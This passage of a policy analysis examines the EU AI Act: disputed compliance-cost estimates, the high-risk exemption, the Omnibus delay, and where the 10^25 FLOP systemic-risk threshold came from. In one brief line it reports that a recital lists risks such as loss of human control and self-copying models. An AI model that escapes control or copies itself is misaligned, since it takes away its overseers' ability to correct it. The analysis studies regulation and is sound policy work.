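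| Share of AI that is high-risk | European Commission, maximum | Renda and colleagues, with discount | Renda and colleagues, without discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.15 billion | €0.36 billion | €0.57 billion |
| 10% | €0.30 billion | €0.73 billion | €1.14 billion |
| 15% | €0.45 billion | €1.09 billion | €1.71 billion |
| 18% | €0.54 billion | €1.31 billion | €2.05 billion |
| 58% | €1.74 billion | €4.21 billion | €6.62 billion |
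| 100% | €3.0 billion | €7.3 billion | €11.4 billion |

The European Commission rounded its own result outwards, to between €100 million and €500 million. The total depends on assumptions other than the high-risk share. With a 15% share, the choice of cost per unit changes the total almost fourfold, and the lower market forecast would roughly halve every figure in the table. The calculation also treats a share of systems as a share of spending. If high-risk systems are more expensive than average, as medical software may well be, 10% of systems could account for far more than 10% of spending.

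### The dispute over 31 billion euros

Three months after the bill, the press reported a much larger figure. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

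On ITIF's website, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) attributes the estimate to the European Commission's impact assessment "and further analyses". CEPS (2021) replied in September that the figures rested on its own study, and the arithmetic supports CEPS's claim. In one row of their tables, Renda and colleagues give the yearly cost to the EU if every AI system had to comply and no firm already did any of the required work. The entries for 2021 to 2025 are €2.7, €3.8, €5.5, €7.9 and €11.4 billion, a total of €31.3 billion. The last entry also fits Tech Monitor's report that the Center for Data Innovation expected costs of more than €10 billion a year by 2025.

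If Mueller's total does come from that row, it is the cost of regulating all AI whatever its risk, an option that the European Commission considered in the impact assessment but did not propose. Under the actual bill, most systems would have had no such duties. Applying the contractors' discount reduces the five-year total from €31.3 billion to €24.2 billion, and also applying their 10% share reduces it to €2.4 billion. Certification by outside bodies would add €2.0 billion. That figure is probably too high, since Renda and colleagues assumed an outside examination for every high-risk system, while the bill let most providers check their own.

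The share of high-risk systems accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two sides, and neither side had measured that share. The way the European Commission arrived at its range gave Mueller some reason to distrust it. But even at 58%, the top of appliedAI's result, the five-year total would be about €18 billion before discounting.

The critics had a stronger case about small companies. A provider of high-risk systems needs a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and documents its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up and getting a first product through assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. For a firm with 50 employees and no such system, they estimated first-year costs of €216,000 to €319,000. These estimates came mainly from one expert on medical software at Philips,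 though six of eleven workshop participants who answered a survey found them the most realistic.

The European Commission's total contains no comparable sum. The Commission assumed that companies needing an outside audit would already have a quality management system. Voss (2022), a German conservative member of the European Parliament, objected that start-ups would have to build one from scratch before they could enter the market. He also pointed to the contractors' admission that the true share of high-risk AI was unknown. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson likewise examined the costs for individual organisations rather than economy-wide totals. They criticised the Commission's analysis and called the Center for Data Innovation a high-profile US lobbyist.

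An economy-wide average is of little use to a start-up that sells one recruitment product. If that product is on the high-risk list, 100% of what the start-up sells is high-risk. The €31 billion figure nevertheless remained in use after the argument ended. In March 2026 it appeared in the headline of an opinion piece, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

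### Did the list rest on evidence?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects to the list itself. He argues that the AI Act is not truly based on risk because it neither provides evidence that the listed uses are dangerous nor weighs their risks against their benefits. An industry association whose members stand to gain from a shorter list supported his paper.

The first half of his objection does not depend on his sponsor, because the Regulatory Scrutiny Board made a similar point in 2020 when it asked for a proper justification of the list. The European Commission then added a table of options it had considered and discarded. The practices it decided against banning outright included predictive policing, AI for allocating social benefits, and AI in border control. The table also mentions the larger pool of uses that officials had screened for the high-risk list, and refers to an annex for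 the result. The Board did not repeat its complaint in its second opinion.

The Board's summary of the draft supports Ebers on benefits. It gives the costs to businesses in euros per application, down to an auditor's daily rate, but describes the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". Anyone weighing costs against benefits for a particular use would have had a figure only for the costs.

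The European Commission came close to answering this objection with the example of a recruitment program that would be profitable only if its provider did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission accepted that the law could drive such a program from the market, and wrote that the fundamental right should prevail over the loss of business. On this view, it is wrong to weigh benefits against risks when one party benefits by violating another's rights. The argument works well for discrimination but is less convincing for safety risks such as a fault in a power grid, where engineers routinely weigh costs and benefits, or for a use that was listed because someone suspected a danger that nobody had documented.

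### An exit for minor tasks

The legislators dealt with part of the problem by adding an exemption. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a system on the list of sensitive uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
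- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, for example to show that a teacher graded one pupil differently from the rest, and a person reviews the result properly.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work, health or reliability. The recruitment chatbot evaluates applicants this way, so its provider cannot use the exemption even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

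The provider decides whether a listed system is exempt, and must show its documented reasons to the authorities if they ask. In 2021 the European Commission considered making every provider assess the risk of its own systems against legal criteria, but chose a fixed list instead. Article 6(3) brings back part of that option. Providers can use it to take a listed system out of the high-risk category, but not to add an unlisted one.

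The exemption also makes the original forecast harder to check. It should lower the share of high-risk systems, since some that appliedAI classified as high-risk, or could not classify, would now be exempt. The number depends on what phrases such as "materially influence" mean. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

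The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May. *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers classification as a whole. Its companion, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), goes through the Annex III list area by area and has separate passages on profiling, self-assessment and attempts to get around the rules. According to a summary in datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the category, but a system poses no significant risk if it does not affect the substance of a decision and therefore its outcome.

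Readers disagreed about whether the drafts shrank the category. Modulos, which sells software for complying with AI rules, listed passages that look like cuts. For instance, the section on critical infrastructure is now tied to another EU law on that subject, and many internal tools of courts are no longer among the examples. But Modulos thought most commentators would be wrong to call this a contraction, and it stressed the difference between the binding text and the European Commission's reading of it. The guidelines give only the Commission's reading, so they cannot remove a use from the list. Industry groups were still responding to the drafts in July 2026. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, from the software association BSA, is one of these responses.

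### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

By then the legislators had postponed the duties. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have started the high-risk duties once standards or other aids were available. The adopted regulation instead starts them in December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, a delay of 16 months, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of one year.

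The postponement gives the recruitment chatbot's provider more time to comply, but the chatbot is still a high-risk system because the list of sensitive uses and the test in Article 6(3) stayed in place. The postponement did not suspend the first bans or the rules for general-purpose models.

Under a separate procedure, the European Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the high-risk list. It completed the first review in 2026, before any of the high-risk duties applied, so it had to judge the list without any experience of enforcement.

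The delay also made the cost forecasts out of date. Renda and colleagues had assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, and both they and the European Commission calculated costs for 2025, but no company had a legal duty to comply with the high-risk rules that year. Some companies certainly spent money on preparing, but the forecasts covered the cost of mandatory compliance.

### Why the duties were late

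The best-documented cause of the postponement is the lack of harmonised standards, which turn phrases like "appropriate accuracy" into working rules. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's website for AI policy, warned of the problem before the postponement. It expected most standards at the end of 2025 or in early 2026 and estimated that a company needs six to twelve months to put one standard into practice. The European standards bodies were planning about 35. The article recommended a delay of at least twelve months.

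Events were worse than that forecast. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, two months after the duties for the listed uses were originally due to begin. A company that needed a year to apply it would finish in October 2027, shortly before the new deadline. Some delay was therefore hard to avoid unless companies complied without the standards. The Act allows this, but companies that do so have to defend their own reading of the law.

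In its proposal, the European Commission also cited member states' slowness in naming the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the law, and a lack of guidance and compliance tools. It was partly to blame, since it was responsible for the guidelines. It planned at least seven more sets, on subjects from the duties of providers to the overlap with data-protection law. Officials would have known when they made the proposal in November that the guidelines were behind, although the missed deadline of February 2026 came too late to have caused it. Companies still had only drafts when the legislators voted.

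Unclear categories contributed less directly to the delay. If they had been the main reason, the Omnibus would probably have rewritten the list or the exemption, and it did neither. Vague terms did make the guidelines slower to write and more important to have. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief from the previous autumn, had proposed a different kind of simplification: clarifying the rules, closing loopholes and resolving overlaps between laws. Extra time is less useful to a provider that cannot tell whether the law applies to it than to one that knows what to do but has not finished.

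Politics explains parts of the proposal that the missing standards do not. A year before the proposal, Meyers (2024) described the change of mood in *Implementing the AI Act*. Ursula von der Leyen had promised that her second European Commission would simplify regulation to help growth, after reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi criticised the quality of recent EU laws. Meyers called the AI Act the first big test of that promise. The proposal fits his account, because much of it had nothing to do with late standards. The Commission also wanted to give its AI Office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models and to let companies use sensitive personal data to detect bias. It proposed more opportunities to test AI under real conditions, with European industries such as carmaking in mind.

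Industry lobbied throughout. Four months before the regulation was adopted, Bonefeld-Dahl argued that makers of machines and medical devices already bore high costs under existing rules and that there was no evidence of harm to justify tight oversight of them. Her argument shows what her association wanted, but not that it obtained the delay, since the standards bodies' timetable gave legislators a reason to act anyway. Lobbying may have had more effect on the other measures, because no deadline gave legislators a separate reason to adopt them. Testing this would require comparing the associations' requests with successive drafts of the regulation.

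## How did a training-compute threshold get from policy papers into law?

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a general-purpose model. Researchers from think tanks and AI companies suggested a threshold of this kind in July 2023, with 10^26 as an example. An EU draft of 28 November 2023 still used 10^26, and a draft eight days later used 10^25. Neither draft explains the change.

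### How to count the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly:

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

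Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. These are roughly the sizes of two Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The token counts are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference in compute comes from the number of parameters.

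The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give as an advantage of compute that it combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. Developers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

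The threshold is a total number of operations, but people often mistake it for a speed because "FLOPS" can also mean operations per second. Even *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a detailed analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, describes the unit in a footnote as a measure of processing speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points to another problem with the unit. Computers can also calculate with whole numbers, and a developer could argue that these calculations are not floating-point operations. The paper therefore advises the EU to count "operations" of any type.

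Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Regulators also have to trust the developer's figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules include no independent technical means of checking that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

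### The 10^26 example and the US order

The Grenoble analysis credits the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank founded in Oxford, with first suggesting that compute be used to regulate capable models. The 2022 study cited in its footnote is weak support for this claim, because the study measured how quickly training compute had grown and did not propose a law.

The better-documented source is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, and his co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI also put the paper on its website. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines "frontier" models as highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argues that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release,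 and that copies can spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and enforcement powers, possibly including licences.

Such rules need a way to identify the models they cover. Anderljung and colleagues described "one simple approach", assuming that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", could be dangerous enough to be covered. They offered the number as an illustration and did not derive it from evidence about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

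In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered large computing clusters, with thresholds of 10^20 operations per second and network connections of 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, counted towards the training threshold, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put compute thresholds into state law.

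The paper and the order used the same number within four months, and the field is small enough that the drafters probably knew the literature, so some influence is likely. But the order cites no source for the number, and officials could have chosen it without reading the paper. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) found no model above 10^26 that December, so the next power of ten would have suited officials who wanted a duty that would begin with the next generation of models.

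### General-purpose models in the EU drafts

The European Commission's 2021 bill hardly mentioned such models. A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles of an EU law, asked suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that built AI systems from them. According to the Grenoble analysis, the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. It expected the maker of a high-risk system to get the information it needed from its suppliers.

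The presidency of the Council changes every six months, and successive presidencies treated general-purpose AI differently. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded it from the law. The French presidency then added a separate title, which extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 under the Czech presidency, a few days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This position kept the French approach but left the details to a later act of the European Commission. A provider could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

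The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it adopted Article 28b, which applied regardless of use to "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts. They would also have needed technical documents, a quality management system and an entry in an EU database.

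Article 28b covered foundation models of any size, and the Council's article sorted general-purpose systems by possible use. A compute threshold therefore entered the EU text only during the final negotiations between the two institutions, after the July paper had appeared. This timing is consistent with the idea coming from the outside policy debate, and it rules out the institutions' earlier positions as the source.

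The Future Society, a think tank that campaigned for stricter rules, reported in December 2023 that the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the same range but cites The Future Society for it, so the two reports are not independent. The upper figure is 100,000 times the lower. A model with one billion parameters would reach the lower figure after training on about 170 billion tokens, so a threshold there would have covered many small research models.

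### The week the threshold changed

Spain held the Council presidency at the end of the negotiations. Its note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), merged the Council's and the Parliament's approaches. It contained two tests that could put a model in the systemic-risk class, one based on compute and the other on the number of business users. The next draft to become public, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dates from 6 December. The negotiators reached a political agreement two days later.

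| Subject | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Draft of 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough for a presumption of significant market impact, a separate route into the class | One of several factors in an annex for decisions on individual models |
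| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Method of updating the threshold | Implementing acts, which give national governments more say | Delegated acts |

The second draft was stricter for the largest models and more lenient for the rest. The lower threshold also brought existing models into the class. The Future Society counted no models above 10^26 and two between 10^25 and 10^26, one from OpenAI and an unconfirmed one from Inflection. According to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, a companion piece from Grenoble, the European Commission thought that only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini probably passed the final threshold. Negotiators who wanted rules for the best models of 2023 had good reason to reject 10^26, which would have left their new category empty.

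Neither draft gives this reason or any other. The text of 6 December marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the European Commission had written at least one earlier version. The change could have come from Commission officials, the Parliament's negotiators or the Spanish presidency. The Future Society wanted binding rules from 10^24 upwards, and 10^25 is one power of ten away from both that figure and the presidency's. A bargain between the two positions might well have ended at 10^25, but no public record shows that one took place.

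It is well documented that an EU draft used 10^26, the number in both the July paper and the US order. The drafters probably took it from one of them, though no citation proves this. The origin of 10^25 is unknown, and neither source can explain it, since both used a higher figure.

The December draft does acknowledge outside sources for another part of the text. One recital lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. These are typical concerns of the literature on frontier models. The recital shows that the drafters were looking at international work on AI risk, but it doesn't cite any specific document.

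### A category borrowed from platform law

The negotiators also had to fit the new models into a law organised by risk. Some proposals had put all general-purpose AI in the high-risk tier. Many people objected because most uses of a chatbot are harmless. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* gives writing poetry as an example. But if a model's tier had depended only on its use, its developer would have had few duties.

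The AI Act's rules on "systemic risk" copy the structure of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. That act gives all online platforms some basic duties. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as effects on elections. Under the AI Act, providers of all general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of the most capable models also have duties on risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity.

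The December draft cites the Digital Services Act by number and contains recitals on how the two laws fit together. For instance, if a very large platform builds a model into its service, the draft presumes that the platform's existing risk management satisfies the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant new risks emerge. Other parts came from a sister law, the Digital Markets Act. That law lets a company dispute its status as a "gatekeeper", a platform so important that other businesses depend on it, and the AI Act similarly lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The AI Act's test of 10,000 business users in the EU also matches a figure in the Digital Markets Act. This match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the number is arbitrary and both laws also let companies contest their classification.

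Critics said the new rules abandoned the risk-based approach, because a model's duties no longer depended on its use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that systemic risks are by nature not tied to one application, so the new category extends the risk-based approach. It adds that the rules affect few developers and help the many companies that build on their models. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* agrees and keeps the European Commission's pyramid, adding systemic risk as a layer just below high risk. It ranks systemic risk there because such risks may never materialise and because the law imposes lighter duties on these models than on high-risk systems, which need a conformity assessment before sale.

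The reply is convincing about the form of the law, which still reserves the heaviest duties for a minority of products, but less convincing about how the law chooses that minority. Platform law uses the number of users, and the number of people exposed is part of any ordinary measure of risk. The November draft of the AI Act also used the number of users, but by December this test had become a secondary factor, and compute was the only number left in the article itself. The drafters kept the name and two-level structure of the platform law but replaced its measure. The Grenoble analysis defends the category but calls the definitions tautological, because they define a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. The negotiators did not settle whether such capabilities are a good measure of risk.

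### Lobbying in two directions

Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025), attributes the late changes to the influence of small European companies. In Wang's account, the EU institutions resisted intense lobbying by large American firms until June 2023. Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany then joined the lobbying and worked with their national governments, and France, Germany and Italy came to oppose strict rules for all general-purpose models. Wang argues that officials trusted the European firms more than the American ones because the European firms shared the EU's aim of technological independence. The result was extra duties for a small class of models and light rules for the rest.

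The drafts partly support Wang. Article 28b would have required risk management for every foundation model, but the final text requires it only for the largest. In the last week, the drafts also dropped the evaluation requirement for ordinary models. But the same lobbying cannot easily explain why the threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25, which brought more models into the strict class.

The Future Society counted six companies with models above 10^24: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was European, so neither a 10^25 nor a 10^26 threshold would have affected a European model at the time. This helps explain why European firms might have accepted the lower figure. Having a high threshold mattered more to Mistral and Aleph Alpha than which of the two figures was chosen.

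The Future Society lobbied for the opposite outcome. It estimated that complying with Article 28b would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, with the highest share for models trained with 10^24 FLOP. For GPT-4, it put the investment at €457 million and the share at 0.22%. The estimates drew partly on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put the cost of a quality management system at €330,000. In its memo, The Future Society called compliance costs negligible and dismissed some of the thresholds under discussion as unreasonably high. The final threshold is ten times as high as the one it recommended, though it may have helped to bring the figure down.

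### The Commission's guidelines of 2025

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. Developers could not easily tell from this definition whether their model qualified. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission published guidelines with a second, much lower compute figure. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

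The draft for public consultation had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission explains in a footnote that its examples of models below 10^23 had come from universities and non-profit research groups, which it did not consider representative of what the law should cover. The 10^23 threshold is meant to match a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. By the formula above, a model with a billion parameters reaches it only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and would fall well below it with 2 trillion.

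Training compute is not the only criterion. A model for playing chess, or one that can only transcribe speech, is outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Like the drafts on high-risk systems, these guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them.

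The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the changes. Suppose the recruitment company from earlier sections fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens of job applications. That takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP limit, so the company would not become a provider of the model. It would still have to meet the high-risk duties for its finished product.

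Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it should use a third of 10^25 as their limit if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Oddly, when the original figure is known, the limit for a very large model can exceed the systemic-risk threshold. A third of the compute for the 405-billion-parameter model, for example, is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that knows the original figure can therefore modify that model with more compute than would classify a new model as having systemic risk, and still not become a provider. A company that does not know the figure reaches its limit at about a quarter of that amount.

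The original developer cannot use the one-third rule to avoid the threshold, because the Act adds together the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, as long as these are meant to improve the model before release. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model trained it with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would pass 10^25. The developer would then have two weeks to notify the European Commission, and could use the notification to argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

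### Is the threshold still 10^25?

The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. In the draft of 6 December 2023, the European Commission "is empowered" to change it. The final text of Article 51, as published by the Commission, uses "shall", which requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical developments make that necessary. It can do so by delegated act, without a new law.

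Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties applied. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also supported a revision. The European Commission planned to brief national governments that September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital law. In February 2026, the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

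By April the European Commission had still not committed to a new threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the existing one in the following months. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines on 2 August 2026. It appears not to have revised the threshold by early December, and its online text of Article 51 still gives 10^25.

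A revision could reasonably raise or lower the threshold. More developers can now afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models, which the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires it to do. That is a reason to raise it. But better training methods produce equally capable models with less compute, so a higher threshold would miss more of the models that match the leaders. The European Commission can designate those individually, but it would have to assess each one, and a compute threshold was appealing largely because it avoided that work.

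## Does sorting models by capability sort them by risk?

Sorting models by capability sorts them only roughly by risk. Training compute gives a fair first indication of what a language model can do, and more capable models can do more damage in some areas, such as helping people develop weapons. But the harm from a model also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what safeguards, and the AI Act's compute threshold measures none of these. The Act also defines systemic risk in a way that nearly confines it to the most advanced models. Moving the threshold would change how many models are subject to extra duties, but not this definition.

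### From compute to systemic risk

The Act's systemic-risk category covers only general-purpose AI models, so it excludes specialised models. In the European Commission's text of Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". A model with such capabilities is classified as having systemic risk.

In the European Commission's text of Article 3, point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Under point 65, systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value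 chain", from a model into the products that companies build on it.

| Inference | Source in the Act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| High training compute means high capability | Article 51(2) | A small model learns from a large one, or a large model learns little from poor data |
| High capability means systemic risk | Article 51(1)(a) | A leading model has few users and strong safeguards |
| Systemic risk comes only from the highest capabilities | Article 3(65) | An older model does the same harm as a new one |

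The legislators knew that compute is only a rough measure of capability. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as "initial". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Inferring risk from capability is a larger assumption. The recital simply states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Yet the Act itself defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both depend on more than capability. Suppose model A can give an attacker twice as much help as model B, but only 1,000 customers can use model A, while a million people have downloaded model B. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, model A has on average 0.1 malicious users and model B has 100. Model B then has 1,000 times as many malicious users, each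 getting half as much help, so it carries 500 times the risk even though model A is more capable.

A more capable model poses more risk than a weaker, more widely available one when a task is so hard that only the more capable model's advice helps an attacker. The weaker model then adds no risk, however many people have it. Capability is therefore a better guide to the risk of a new biological weapon than to the risk of fraud or discrimination, which weaker models can also cause.

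Article 51, read literally, classifies a model as a systemic risk based only on its capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this cannot be right, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would then count as a systemic risk. On their reading, a model must also meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). *Article 52* (European Commission) supports this reading, because the provider of a model above the threshold may argue that it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics".

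### What "specific" means

The word "specific" in Article 3(65) is the hardest to interpret. Hacker and colleagues find three possible readings, which give very different results for a risk such as help with cyberattacks.

On the strictest reading, a category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. That would exclude cyberattacks, because older models can help with them too, and almost every other category. On a looser reading, the risk only has to be much greater in the most advanced models, so cyberattacks qualify as long as the newest models give attackers far more help than older ones. On the loosest reading, the risk only has to arise from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Those abilities include writing text, so nearly any harm from a chatbot could qualify.

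Hacker and colleagues prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the middle one is the law. Another recital describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities, and the European Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as a distinguishing feature of the most advanced models. A risk that is equally large in old and new models is therefore not systemic, even if it is very large. Hacker and colleagues give the example of people using image models well behind the leading ones to make fake nude pictures of others.

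The comparison with "the most advanced" models also shifts over time. Suppose a model leads the field in 2025, and banks and hospitals build it into their software. By 2027 it no longer matches the most advanced models, but the banks and hospitals still depend on it. The compute presumption reduces this problem, because a model's training compute does not shrink as its rivals improve. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticizes the definition as circular, as does the Grenoble analysis.

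### Systemic risk in finance

Bankers and financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before the AI Act. If one bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money and may fail too, and frightened customers may then withdraw their money from sound banks. Hacker and colleagues quote a standard definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott, who write of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". A 2010 EU regulation similarly defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system with serious consequences for the wider economy.

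In finance, then, the danger comes from the connections between institutions. The AI Act locates it in the capabilities of individual models, which Hacker and colleagues consider a basic mistake. They would judge a risk by its scale, by whether it harms society beyond the sum of individual injuries, by whether people can undo the damage, and by how easily one failure sets off others. They describe four levels at which such risks can arise:

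- **A single model.** Many organisations depend on the same model, so one fault appears in all their products at once.
- **Several models.** Different models fail together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. Financial firms that rely on such models might all sell at the same moment.
- **A model and a platform.** A social network spreads what a model produces. The example is Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent on the network X.
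- **A model and an institution.** Police forces, banks or public authorities build a model into their decisions. A program that predicts crime from biased records can send officers back to the same districts again and again.

None of these requires a leading model. Suppose five employers each use a recruitment chatbot, like the one in earlier sections, that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the chatbots make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. An inspector who examined the chatbots one at a time would find the same error rate in both cases. The shared model could have this effect even if it were trained with a tenth of the compute in the EU threshold.

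The contrast with finance is less sharp than Hacker and colleagues suggest. The Act's definition mentions reach and spread across the value chain, so it takes some account of connections. Financial regulators also single out individual firms. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, ranks the largest banks for extra capital requirements, but its scores include size, links to other institutions and how hard a bank would be to replace. A comparable score for AI models would count the companies that depend on a model and the alternatives available to them.

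Finance also has data that AI regulators lack. Banks can report what they owe one another, and economists can study past crises. Carey points out that many of the risks attributed to general-purpose models are speculative and spread across society, and that they come partly from how people use the technology. In Carey's view, "systemic risk" in the Act is a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do. This may explain why legislators chose a number they could specify, even though it measured something other than risk.

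### Hallucinations as a test

Hacker and colleagues test the definitions on hallucinations, the false or misleading statements that language models produce. In one comparison they cite, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now long out of date. Other studies also found that larger and newer models hallucinate less. The risk that a given answer is false therefore falls as capability rises, the opposite of what Article 3(65) requires.

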